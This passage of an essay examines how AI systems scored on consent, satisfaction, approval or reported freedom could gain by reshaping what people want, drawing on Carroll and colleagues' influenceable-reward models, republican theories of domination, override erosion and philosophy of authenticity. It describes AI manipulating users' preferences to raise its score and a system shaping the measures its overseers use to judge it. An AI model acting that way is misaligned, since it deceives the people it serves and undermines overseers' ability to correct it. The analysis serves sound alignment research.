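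Yudkowsky raises an objection to his own conclusion. Once the AI has given you the $250, it is gone, and if you then stop working you will have $250 and nothing more. To say that you weren't in control, you have to care how the AI decided on its gift as well as what it gave. Yudkowsky accepts this. He would not mind who cured cancer, or how, but he thinks people may reasonably want to steer their own lives as well as get good results. One commenter suggested that what matters is whether the final results would have differed in proportion if you had worked more or less, given what the AI would have done in each case. This simpler account seems right, and it makes the question one about the AI's policy, which designers can examine without settling any debate about free will.

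Yudkowsky also worries about help that preserves the link between action and outcome but is so reliable that people stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. The flat gift avoids the first problem but may well cause this one. He argues that lying about how reliable the help is wouldn't solve this, because people want to actually steer their lives, not just believe that they do.

His tentative remedy is a world with better rules and no further meddling. People can't plead with gravity, but they can learn how it works and use it. Similarly, when courts follow precedent, people can plan around the law. An AI could improve the rules people live under, keep them stable and simple enough to understand, and otherwise leave people alone. For the resident, this might mean a published wage subsidy that applies to every nurse instead of an offer calculated for her.

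Stable rules would prevent the individual tailoring that makes top-ups and personal defaults so effective, but an AI that forecasts well could still pick, from thousands of possible rulebooks, the one under which most residents become bookkeepers. Commenters on the essay also pointed out that good rules may be hard to keep simple. Yudkowsky himself rates modern legal systems poorly because no one can know all the regulations.

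### Wanting less and pleasing the doorkeeper

The resident can also lose freedom when the AI does nothing to her options, as Berlin and Pettit's argument about doors shows. The argument starts from Thomas Hobbes's view that a man is free if nothing hinders him from doing what he has a will to do. Hobbes thought that secretly closing a tennis court puts no obstacle in the way of a man who doesn't want to play.

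Berlin objected that a person could then become free by wanting less. A prisoner would only have to lose the wish to leave. Since that is absurd, freedom must require that the unchosen doors are open too. Pettit puts the difference in terms of probabilities. On Hobbes's view, a person with two options, A and B, is more likely to be free the smaller this sum is:

P(A) × P(interference if A) + P(B) × P(interference if B)

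Let A be nursing, which the AI would certainly block, and B bookkeeping, which it would never block. If the chance that the resident tries for nursing is 60%, the sum is 0.6. If something reduces that chance to 1%, the sum falls to 0.01, although the AI would still block nursing. A designer who scored the AI on how rarely it frustrates people would be using Hobbes's formula, and the AI could improve its score by changing people's preferences. Berlin requires the probability of interference to be low for each option separately.

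Pettit applies the same reasoning to Berlin. Suppose every door is open, but only because a doorkeeper who could close any of them happens to like you. If open doors were enough for freedom, you could free yourself from a hostile doorkeeper by flattering him until he relented. Pettit finds this as absurd as the prisoner's solution. His example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges her but could stop at any time. For Pettit, freedom requires that interference with each option stay unlikely even if the powerful party turns hostile.

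Freedom as non-domination is the central idea of the republican tradition in political philosophy. Its standard illustration, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a well-meaning master who mostly leaves his slaves alone. The slaves face little interference, yet many people find it deeply counterintuitive to say that they have a good deal of freedom.

Some liberals resist the move from defining freedom as having open options to defining it as having no one with the power to close them. In *Domination and Freedom*, Boccacci (2023) argues that a benevolent master reduces the value of the slave's freedom but not its quantity. The disagreement matters for political theory, but on either account, scoring an AI by open options and signed consent would miss the loss.

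### Can a powerful AI avoid being the doorkeeper?

Pettit defines domination as having the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that someone else is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the party interfering to track the interests and opinions of the people affected. A democratic state can therefore tax its citizens without dominating them if they can effectively contest what it does.

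Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this definition to a superintelligent AI that means well, and argues that people would be no freer under it than under a benevolent dictator. Asking people what they want and carrying out their wishes would not make them free. The power of governments is compatible with freedom only because citizens who remain unconvinced can check it, ultimately by overthrowing them, and people could not overthrow a superintelligence. Even a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone would not be enough, because it would still be able to. Only an AI that was unable to act against people's interests would leave them free. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build one, and adds that fixing its motives permanently would also make permanent any mistake about what those interests are. He concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason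 to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

Sparrow expects people to work at pleasing such an AI, as pets do. This makes Pettit's doorkeeper relevant to the consent rule. A resident who knows that the AI allocates flats may volunteer for bookkeeping before anyone suggests it. The AI has not changed her options or even made her an offer, so the inspector's records would contain no violations.

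Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument implies that we should hope there is no all-powerful and perfectly good God, because such a God could also interfere in human choices without human control. Many people hope the opposite. Luck suggests that we should want optimal rather than maximal freedom. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that prepares to wipe out every alien civilization that might threaten its comforts. An AI that could step in would dominate humanity, but the future in which it steps in is plainly better.

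This is a good argument that the benefits of domination can outweigh its harms. It doesn't show that domination leaves people free, and Luck doesn't claim that it does. It also depends on the AI interfering only for the right reasons. A system with a slightly wrong idea of autonomy wouldn't do that, and Luck is not particularly confident that a real AI would.

The obvious safeguard is an override that lets people reverse what the AI does. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* accepts that something like this works for central banks, because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. For a system far more capable than its overseers, a formal override is not enough unless people can use it in practice. Reforming the institution may not make that possible, because the system's domination of people comes from the gap in ability rather than from any particular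 design. The paper also warns that such a system could shape the measures people use to judge its record. Some of these problems might ease if the system's reasoning turns out to be hidden from people but still within their understanding.

The choice to override an AI can also lose its substance. A city council may keep its legal right to switch off an AI that runs the water supply long after the last engineers who could run the supply by hand have retired. If the council relies on the AI's reports, it may not learn that it has a reason to switch the AI off.

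### An AI that has to ask

The novella *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), written under the name Iceman, takes a consent rule to its extreme. It illustrates the idea but is not evidence of what real systems would do. In the story, a company builds an AI to run an online game based on the television series *My Little Pony* and gives it the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". The AI finds that it can do this best by uploading people's minds into the game, but its programmer has forbidden it to upload anyone without consent.

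The AI keeps to the rule and forces nobody, but it studies each person closely to find the offer and the moment most likely to produce a yes. Whenever someone leaves for the game, those who remain have fewer colleagues, shops and friends, so refusing becomes harder for them. The AI benefits from this effect, which a rule about individual consent doesn't address. The same could happen in the city without any uploading. If most employers and applicants start using the AI's job-matching service, the independent agencies close, and a resident who never agreed to use it has nowhere else to look.

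The AI's persuasion succeeds because the author chose that outcome, and a real system might fail. The story is still useful because its ending divides readers. The people in the game are mostly happy, and some readers consider the game a utopia.

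## How can a system lead people to choose freely what it favours?

The AI in *Friendship Is Optimal* studied people to find an offer they would accept. A more thorough system could change what people want, so that they ask for what the system favours before anyone offers it.

Suppose 300 residents of the city want to train as nurses this year, and the college has 100 places. The designers score the AI on the share of residents who get their first choice. It could fund 200 more places at £40,000 each, for £8 million. Or it could spend £500 on each of 200 applicants, £100,000 in total, on well-chosen articles, a free taster course and an introduction to an accountant who enjoys the job, until they would rather be bookkeepers. Either way, the share among these residents rises from a third to 100%. With the second approach, the AI would have closed no option, threatened nobody and perhaps told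 no lies, and each of the 200 would sincerely say that she chose her work freely.

Designers would have the same problem if they scored the AI on how free residents say they feel, or on whether residents later approve of what it did. Mitelut and colleagues expected an AI scored on approval to tend to change people whenever that is easier than changing their circumstances, and this applies to all three scores. The AI can do this without planning to manipulate anyone. If it tries thousands of ways to arrange the news and keeps those that raise the score, some of those it keeps will raise it by changing the readers.

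### An AI that can change its judge

In the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, a fixed function scores the AI's actions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, describes the world and the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions. Each action can change both the world and the cognitive state. Every cognitive state has its own scoring function, which scores all actions, including those the AI takes while the person is in a different state. For example, a man may have one view while sober about whether a barman should serve him when he is drunk, and a different view once he is drunk.

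Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. He becomes a conspiracy theorist if it shows him the theories, and keeps or returns to his ordinary outlook if it does nothing. The two versions of Bob score the AI's actions as follows.

| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | 100 | −100 |

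Suppose the AI maximizes the total of Bob's scores, each based on his preferences at the time. Bob gives the first conspiracy video −100 because he hates it, but watching it changes his preferences, so he gives every later one 100. If the AI leaves him alone, he gives each step 10. Over two steps, influencing him totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, influencing him totals 100 and leaving him alone totals 30. The AI therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Over ten steps, he gets what he wants nine times, so a designer who checked only the share of wishes granted would see a 90% success rate.

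One might object that if ordinary Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first video at minus a million. Carroll and colleagues reply that the other Bob could then raise his own scores to match, and this could go on forever. They add that the total makes sense only if a point from one version of Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which philosophers dispute.

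Adding up points from different selves can even lead the AI to do something that every self opposes. In another of their examples, a person in an ordinary state gives the AI 5 points for leaving her alone and 0 for influencing her. Once influenced, she gives 25 points for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Both versions prefer to be left alone, by the same margin. But over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because influence makes her score everything more generously. A survey of how free people feel has the same weakness, because some people give higher marks than others for the same life.

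### How far ahead the AI plans

Bob would have been safe from an AI that planned only two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove that planning far enough ahead creates an incentive to influence people in a wider class of cases. Their theorem covers settings with finitely many situations, no randomness, and two cognitive states, where the change from the first to the second is permanent. Suppose the AI maximizes the total of moment-by-moment scores, and the changed person would give it a higher long-run average score than it could ever earn from the unchanged person. Then, if the AI plans far enough ahead, every best policy changes the person.

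The proof works because the AI loses points only once for changing someone but keeps gaining points afterwards. If it loses 1,000 points and then gains one extra point a day, it makes up the loss in under three years, and a system that manages people's careers would plan much further ahead. The theorem is about the best policy, so it doesn't show that a real AI would find that policy. It doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers when the AI leaves him alone, but the same arithmetic applies to him.

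Shorter planning doesn't reliably prevent this kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a news recommender that can show ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher score at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned, so she then scores everything lower. A recommender that looks one step ahead picks the clickbait because it doesn't account for the later loss. One that looks further ahead picks the news, and YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to influence the user in slower ways, such as building a habit she can't break.

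Some kinds of influence benefit an AI only if it plans a moderate number of steps ahead. In one constructed case, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. The AI gains from influencing the person only if it plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead. To choose a safe planning horizon, designers would have to know how these rewards change over time, and a real system has many kinds of influence available, each with its own pattern of rewards.

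The people who build a recommender may not know how far ahead it plans. For example, a recommender may look short-sighted because it picks one video at a time, choosing whichever it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining it on data from its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session. They note that real recommenders are messier than this, which may weaken the effect.

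### Which self should the AI listen to?

Adding up the moment-by-moment scores fails for Bob, so designers could let some other version of the person judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The failures in the table come from small invented examples, which prove that an objective can go wrong but not how often.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
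| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob, because his new self will be pleased |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so almost any influence is allowed if it works |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early views, and can still push people into lives they come to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the AI | Gives no credit for helping people develop beyond that, and can still push them into lives they hate |
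| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how the person's evaluations develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no planning | Picks clickbait, and makes the AI less useful |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers consider correct | Designers must choose that self, and serving it can still change the person into someone else |
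| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, compared with inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive. Under it, the AI converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead, because the converted Bob scores the conversion at 100 and the ordinary Bob would have scored inaction at 10. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. If its training rewarded her later satisfaction, the assistant may have learned that soothing her worries works better than nagging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

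They argue that existing methods resemble some of these objectives. Training a recommender on clicks comes close to real-time reward, since users click on what they want at that moment. Training a language model on people's ratings comes close to final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, because nobody designed the methods with changing preferences in mind.

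### Lock-in and the would-be poet

An AI that follows Bob's initial preferences gains nothing by giving him new ones, and it leaves ordinary Bob alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers measured his preferences, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy material. If he loses interest, it draws him back, whatever he now says he wants. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again might not help, because if the AI has kept him the same, he will probably ask to stay that way.

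Lock-in can also stop people from discovering what they like. The paper describes a cooking game in which the player scores by carrying onions to a pot and finished soups to a counter, and comes to enjoy whichever task he does. Suppose he at first cares only about the soups, but thinks of dropping an onion in the pot. A robot serving his initial taste has a reason to block him, because one onion would leave him liking both tasks equally. In the city, an AI serving the tastes a resident had at eighteen would have the same reason to keep her away from an evening class she might enjoy.

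A case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows that an AI can serve a person's initial self and still lead that person's preferences to change. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he has never pursued it and knows it may not make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he lives as a poet, he will hate it. An AI that serves the ambitious Derek encourages him to write and keeps him writing after he changes his mind. By then he scores his life at −10 a step, but the AI disregards those scores because it serves only his initial self.

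The real-time reward objective harms Bob but protects Derek, while the initial reward objective protects ordinary Bob but harms Derek. A designer who tested either objective only on the man it protects could easily have approved it.

### When every possible self has a veto

We can say that an AI influenced someone only if we know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, which is how the person's evaluations would have developed if the AI had always done nothing. By this standard, an AI influences the person if its policy changes that development at all, or changes the probabilities of the different ways it might go.

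One proposed objective, ParetoUD, builds on this baseline. A policy is acceptable only if every self the person could become scores it at least as high as inaction. The AI then picks an acceptable policy to which no other acceptable policy is better for one self without being worse for another. This permits influence that all the selves welcome. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the AI can talk Taylor into either career. The stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so either kind of persuasion is acceptable.

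For Bob, only inaction passes, because each version of him objects to what the other wants. Inaction always passes because the test compares every policy with it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings it may be the only policy that does. The problem probably gets worse as AI becomes more capable, though they don't make this argument. A more persuasive AI can turn a person into a wider range of selves, and each one gets a veto. A fanatical self that the AI could produce, but never would, might block help that every ordinary version of the person wants.

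The rule allows the AI to choose Taylor's career but doesn't favour cooking over teaching. Carroll and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily, though they suggest a fairer method might exist. If the city were short of teachers, its AI could break every tie in favour of teaching, and everyone who became a teacher as a result would agree that the AI had helped.

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a cleverer formula would solve all this. In their example, Diana is lying on the couch, tired, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energized she wants them even for the times when she is tired. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, with nudging in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would side with the energized Diana and the ordinary Bob, but a rule based only on the numbers can't do both. Designers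 also need an account of which changes in a person's wants are legitimate.

The inaction baseline is also hard to define. For the news recommender, Carroll and colleagues chose ordinary news as the equivalent of doing nothing, but admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. For an AI that already runs the city's schools, inaction could mean closing them, keeping last year's timetable or handing them to human head teachers, and children would grow up wanting different things in each case.

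### Which measures of autonomy invite shaping?

Carroll and colleagues didn't analyse measures of autonomy, so the following is inferred from their model. Measuring autonomy by the share of choices granted works like real-time reward, and gives the AI an incentive to make people want whatever is easy to supply. Later approval works like final reward and is worse, because a single successful change to people's preferences at the end can make them approve of everything that came before. A life plan that the resident signs at eighteen works like initial reward, and risks locking the resident into that plan.

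Reported freedom also works like real-time reward, with the added danger of generous marking. It also depends on how the survey words the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants compared paths through a simple game. The researchers reworded the question to make people's answers fit one theory of how people judge such paths. The new wording shifted the answers significantly, but towards a rival theory. People's stated preferences are evidently easy to shift but hard to shift in a chosen direction, at least for human researchers with one attempt. An AI that could test thousands of wordings on a whole city would probably have more control over the direction.

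Empowerment and goal-attainment power seem to avoid this problem, because neither formula includes what the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives changing preferences as one reason to build assistants this way, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* takes as a working hypothesis that such an AI can be both safe and useful. These measures do remove the incentive at work in the case of the 200 nursing applicants.

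Byrnes's objection still applies. An AI that values people's power has a reason to stop them from wanting to use it up. Suppose a resident has 5 bits of empowerment a year while she keeps her savings and 2 bits a year once she has spent them. She plans to spend them on a long journey after two years. Over ten years, her total would be 2 × 5 + 8 × 2 = 26 bits. If the AI talks her out of wanting to travel, the total is 50. The score doesn't include her wishes, but an AI that can predict her behavior from them would gain 24 bits by changing them. An AI that averaged over every goal she might have, instead of predicting what she will do, would miss this opportunity, but it would also be worse at planning for her.

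The AI could shape other people as well. When it calculates one person's power, it treats everyone else as part of her surroundings. In the grid worlds of Yang and colleagues, the assistant stood on a bystander's goal. If it had been good at persuasion, it could have made the bystander want to go elsewhere. An AI that served only the resident could increase her power by persuading her neighbours to enjoy doing her favours.

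Carroll and colleagues define an incentive broadly enough to cover these cases. Under their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's evaluations develop, whether or not the change itself is rewarded. They give the example of an AI rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. Its objective doesn't refer to anyone's preferences, but its random behavior could still change them.

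When a measure ignores people's actual goals, the AI therefore seems to gain nothing by making them want what is easy to provide, but it may gain by making them thrifty, ambitious or reluctant to commit themselves. That is probably an improvement, since people who keep their options open can still change their minds. No experiment has tested this, because the simulated people in the empowerment studies had no preferences that an assistant could alter.

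### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

Later theorists have mostly accepted that AI systems will influence what people want, and have asked how to limit that influence. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that requiring approval from every possible self makes alignment trivial, because an AI can always meet the requirement by doing nothing. They propose instead that the AI improve people's well-being, as best it can estimate that well-being, subject to five constraints.

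- Inner coherence: the AI may not create too much conflict between a person's urges, goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, the person must not regret too much of what happened.
- Bounded influence: the AI may move a person's preferences only so far in total, and only so far at each step, compared with a chosen baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences must not be expected to grow.
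- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is of what someone wants, the more it should protect their ability to shape their own future.

Several of these constraints would help the people in the examples above. Epistemic integrity would stop the AI from feeding Bob conspiracy theories, if the theories are false and designers can establish that. It would also have stopped the father who let his son meet only miserable musicians, since the boy ended up with a false picture of how musicians live. Reflective endorsement would permit Alice's guilt-free junk food because she is content at the end, so protecting her depends on the other constraints.

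Bounded influence can be measured against a baseline other than inaction. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a teaching system with a human tutor. For the city, designers could compare the AI with a human careers adviser and allow it to sway residents only a little more than the adviser would. Kanwal and Tran concede that limits measured against no intervention are wrong for someone whose present wants come from addiction or discrimination, because leaving those wants alone can also harm the person's agency.

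Their formula for bounded influence mistakenly compares only the average preferences a person would have under the AI and under the baseline. Suppose the resident is indifferent to nursing, at 0 on a scale from −10 to 10, and would stay that way under the baseline. If the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to make her love nursing (10) or hate it (−10), her average preference is still 0, so the formula gives an influence of zero. Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of every way her preferences might develop. Using a distance between those probabilities under the AI and under the baseline would fix the constraint.

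Kanwal and Tran leave the size of the influence budget, the method of measuring preferences and the choice of baseline to later research, and they have not tested the scheme. It improves on a flat ban because it lets designers distinguish a small, slow, truthful influence from a large, fast, misleading one. But an AI that maximized its score within the limits would use the whole budget on whichever changes raised its score most.

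### Shaping without any incentive

All the systems so far changed people because it raised a score. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study a personal assistant that doesn't maximize anything. It keeps a model of its user's values and updates it gradually. Because the user relies on it, her values drift towards the model, which describes what she valued some time ago. Meanwhile conditions in society change, and she tries to adapt. When conditions change at a steady speed v, her values end up trailing behind them by

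lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

where α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its model of her, λ is how fast it updates the model, and w is how fast she learns from experience. With their default settings for these three (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05) and a speed of 0.002 a step, the lag is 0.08. It would be 0.04 if the assistant had no pull. Raising the pull to 0.5 increases it to 0.24, six times the lag she would have by herself. If the pull stays at 0.1 but the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 0.048.

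Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady change, a stronger pull always increases the combined error of user and assistant. The user may not notice, because her values have moved towards the assistant's picture of her, and in the model she keeps using the assistant as long as the two match. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In a simulation of a sudden, extreme change in conditions, users with a weak pull (0.1) adapted quickly, while those with a strong pull (0.5) stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily. Flattery makes the trap harder to leave, because it hides how out of date the assistant's picture is.

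This is a toy model, and its results depend on two assumptions. The researchers built the assistant's pull into the model, much as Mitelut and colleagues built the nudge into their simulation. They also assumed that each set of conditions has a best set of values to hold, though they say resisting what society rewards can sometimes be a moral duty. Still, the model shows that removing the incentive to shape people would not be enough, because an assistant that faithfully reflects what someone used to want can hold her back even if it gains nothing.

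Across many people, the effect could reinforce itself. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) develops a formal model in which AI systems learn beliefs from people, people learn them back from the systems, and the population may settle on something false. Faster updating, the remedy in Tomašev and colleagues' model, doesn't break this loop, since the system would only be quicker to copy the beliefs it had helped to spread. It also brings the AI closer to serving people as they are at each moment, which is dangerous if the AI plans ahead, though safe if it only imitates. An assistant that updates quickly also has to tell a real change of mind from a passing one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that it should follow people's later judgements when these are better considered, and sometimes ignore them when they are not.

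People can also push back. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users whose clicks don't match their real interests, and who commit to a way of behaving to steer a recommendation algorithm towards better material. They can succeed, but the burden is heavy because they have to give up things they would enjoy now to influence what they see later. The burden is much lighter if the system lets them signal what they want through some otherwise pointless effort. A resident could use such a signal to stop the city's AI from sending her articles about accountancy, as long as she still wanted it to stop.

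## Which changes in what a person wants are the person's own?

Suppose the resident stops objecting to the articles about accountancy and begins to enjoy them. She may have found out something true about herself, or the AI may have worn her down. A ban on changing anyone's wants would prevent both, along with most of what good teachers, careers advisers and friends do. Designers therefore need a rule for telling which changes are the person's own.

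Most philosophical theories of autonomy require both competence and authenticity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, but they differ over what makes a desire authentic, or the person's own. Philosophers developed these theories with human cases in mind, so any claim about what an optimizer would do with one of them is an inference.

### Wanting what one wants to want

Harry Frankfurt's theory starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. He describes three addicts who all crave a drug. The unwilling addict wants not to act on his craving. The willing addict is glad to have his, and an introduction titled *Frankfurt's Theory* adds that if it faded, he would do whatever it took to get it back. The wanton has no view about his craving. For Frankfurt, a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it wholeheartedly and wants it to move her. Gerald Dworkin's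 similar theory adds that her reflection must be independent of manipulation. Neither theory restricts what she may want, so a person who reflects and decides to live at someone else's command can be autonomous.

Designers could ask residents which of their desires they are glad to have, and score the AI on the percentage they are glad of. If a resident smokes and hates it, the AI could spend a year helping her quit or a week persuading her to like being a smoker. Either would raise the score, because she would no longer have an unwanted desire to smoke. If the score instead penalized inner conflicts, the AI could turn her into a wanton, someone who has no such conflicts because she never thinks about what she wants.

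The wording of the question also matters, because "identify" is ambiguous. If the survey asks whether a desire is part of her, she can truthfully say yes to an addiction. If it asks whether she approves of the desire, she may say no to her shyness or her temper, even though they are as much hers as anything is, and the AI would gain by removing them. Frankfurt later explained identification as being satisfied with one's motives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes this satisfaction as a lack of "restlessness or resistance". Constant reassurance or a sedative could produce that.

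A deeper objection is that someone can shape the higher desires too. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that moving up a level never guarantees autonomy, because indoctrination may also have produced the desires at that level. Designers could require the person to endorse her second-level desires at a third level, but the AI could then shape that level as well. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two ways of stopping this regress. Frankfurt and Michael Bratman rely on the structure of the person's mind, while Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele rely on the procedure by which she came to endorse her desires. The structural approach has an obvious gap, since a good enough hypnotist could install both the desire and its endorsement.

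### A philosopher with someone else's values

In Mele's best-known case, Ann works at philosophy twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but prefers a more varied life, and has thought hard about why. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values overnight and erase any of her own that compete with them. Beth now endorses long days in the office as wholeheartedly as Ann does.

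A score based only on people's present minds would be the same for both women. Beth's ability to criticize herself doesn't solve this problem. Weimer (2009) points out in *Beyond History* that brainwashers can make implanted values so central that the victim judges the rest of her life by them and seldom judges the values themselves. Frankfurt appears to accept that two people with matching minds do not differ in the way that matters. Weimer thinks they must, and that only their histories can explain the difference. An AI built on Frankfurt's theory could do to the rejected nursing applicants what the dean did to Beth and count each case as a success.

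Christman's historical theory is the best-known attempt to rule this out. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, grants that nobody makes their own character out of nothing, but holds that people's preferences must still be their own in some important sense. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions for being autonomous with respect to a desire:

- The person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended.
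- Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Christman later replaced the test of resistance with one of alienation. Under the new test, a desire is authentic if the person, after reflecting critically on how it arose, would neither judge it negatively nor recoil from it. This works well for the boy whose father let him meet only miserable musicians, since the boy would presumably be furious to find out. It also allows desires formed through education to count as authentic, since a woman who learns how her teacher got her interested in chemistry is usually grateful.

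To apply this test, the city's designers could give each resident a record of how the AI had influenced her and count how many of the resulting desires she rejects. The AI could keep the count low by influencing people only in ways they would accept. It could also choose which true facts to put at the top of the record. Or it could lead a resident to believe that it doesn't matter where her desires come from. She would then reject none of them, so this one change would let thousands of others pass the test.

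The person who reads the record is also the person the AI has changed. If someone showed Beth evidence that she had been brainwashed, she might well be thankful for the brainwashing, because she now values philosophy above nearly everything else. Her reaction depends on her present mind, which the brainwashers altered. Weimer raises this problem for Christman's later theory.

Ordinary culture can have the same effect more slowly. The philosopher Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well, has many friends, and spends a lot of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on them. He argues that the idea is so ingrained that she wouldn't have resisted it even if she had been aware of absorbing it. An AI that ran the city's schools and chose its news could instil ideas just as deeply.

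Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, acknowledges that requiring self-reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Designers might therefore let the AI predict what each resident would say if she understood herself perfectly, but the AI would then be evaluating its own conduct.

### Being able to change back

In 1993 Mele proposed a further requirement, that a person autonomously keeps a desire only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge that she should. For example, an addiction researcher decides, after careful thought, to make herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but by then she can't get rid of the craving, so she no longer keeps it autonomously even though it developed that way.

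An optimizer could exploit the "or" in this condition, satisfying it either by treating the researcher's addiction or by convincing her with respectable arguments that the experiment is worth continuing.

Mele left that condition out of his fuller theory, which says that a person is compelled to have a value if, among other things, she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, and the bypassing left her practically unable to shed it. Beth counts as compelled on this account. But a designer who banned only influence that met both conditions would still allow an AI to bypass a person's control as long as she could shed the resulting value. The AI could give a resident a taste for bookkeeping through thousands of cues she never noticed, then open a free clinic where anyone could have such tastes removed, which she would have no wish to use.

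### The fox and the grapes

A person's preferences can change without anyone manipulating them. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that he doesn't want them. Jon Elster uses the fable to explain adaptive preferences, in which people unconsciously stop wanting what they can't have because the frustration is unpleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes his description of this as a "blind psychic process". Losing interest in the grapes after learning that they are sour would be a different kind of change.

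An AI scored on whether people's wants are satisfied could rely on this process. It may not have to spend £500 persuading each rejected nursing applicant to prefer bookkeeping. If it rejects an applicant and waits, she may persuade herself. She would then no longer count as frustrated, like Berlin's prisoner who loses the wish to leave.

An AI that respects autonomy has to decide whether to discount adaptive preferences. Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences are autonomous, and the hard cases come from oppression. Martha Nussbaum describes poor working women in India who stay with violent husbands. One of them, Vasanti, thought the abuse was painful but something women have to put up with. Some theorists regard preferences like these as the clearest examples of a lack of autonomy. Marilyn Friedman argues that a woman who stays may have thought it through and found that her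 religious or moral beliefs about marriage matter most to her. Friedman would call that choice autonomous, though less so than the choices of someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. Uma Narayan describes women of the Pirzadi community in India who live in seclusion and veil in public, and she objects to treating such women as dupes. They say openly that these practices limit their education and movement, and they also value the propriety and standing they gain from them.

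The objection to discounting people's wishes is paternalism, which means interfering with someone against her will for her own good. Even a well-meaning AI would often misjudge whose wishes to discount. Suppose one in ten contented residents is like the fox, and the AI classifies residents with 90% accuracy. Among 1,000 contented residents, it would correctly identify 90 of the 100 foxes and wrongly flag 90 of the other 900. Half of the people whose wishes it discounted would have meant what they said. An AI that gained by moving people into other jobs would probably do worse. Everyone's wants have formed under some limits, so it could call almost any inconvenient preference adaptive.

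Designers can avoid part of this dilemma by making the lost option available again. If the AI funds more nursing places, former applicants who still want one can take it, and nobody has to judge whether the others have sincerely lost interest. Diana Meyers, who studies autonomy and female genital cutting, praises education programmes that invited women to explore their own feelings and to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. These programmes try to improve how people reflect instead of overruling what they conclude. An optimizer could still distort both approaches, for instance by offering the nursing place twenty years too late or by choosing every story the women hear.

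### Judging the want or the circumstances

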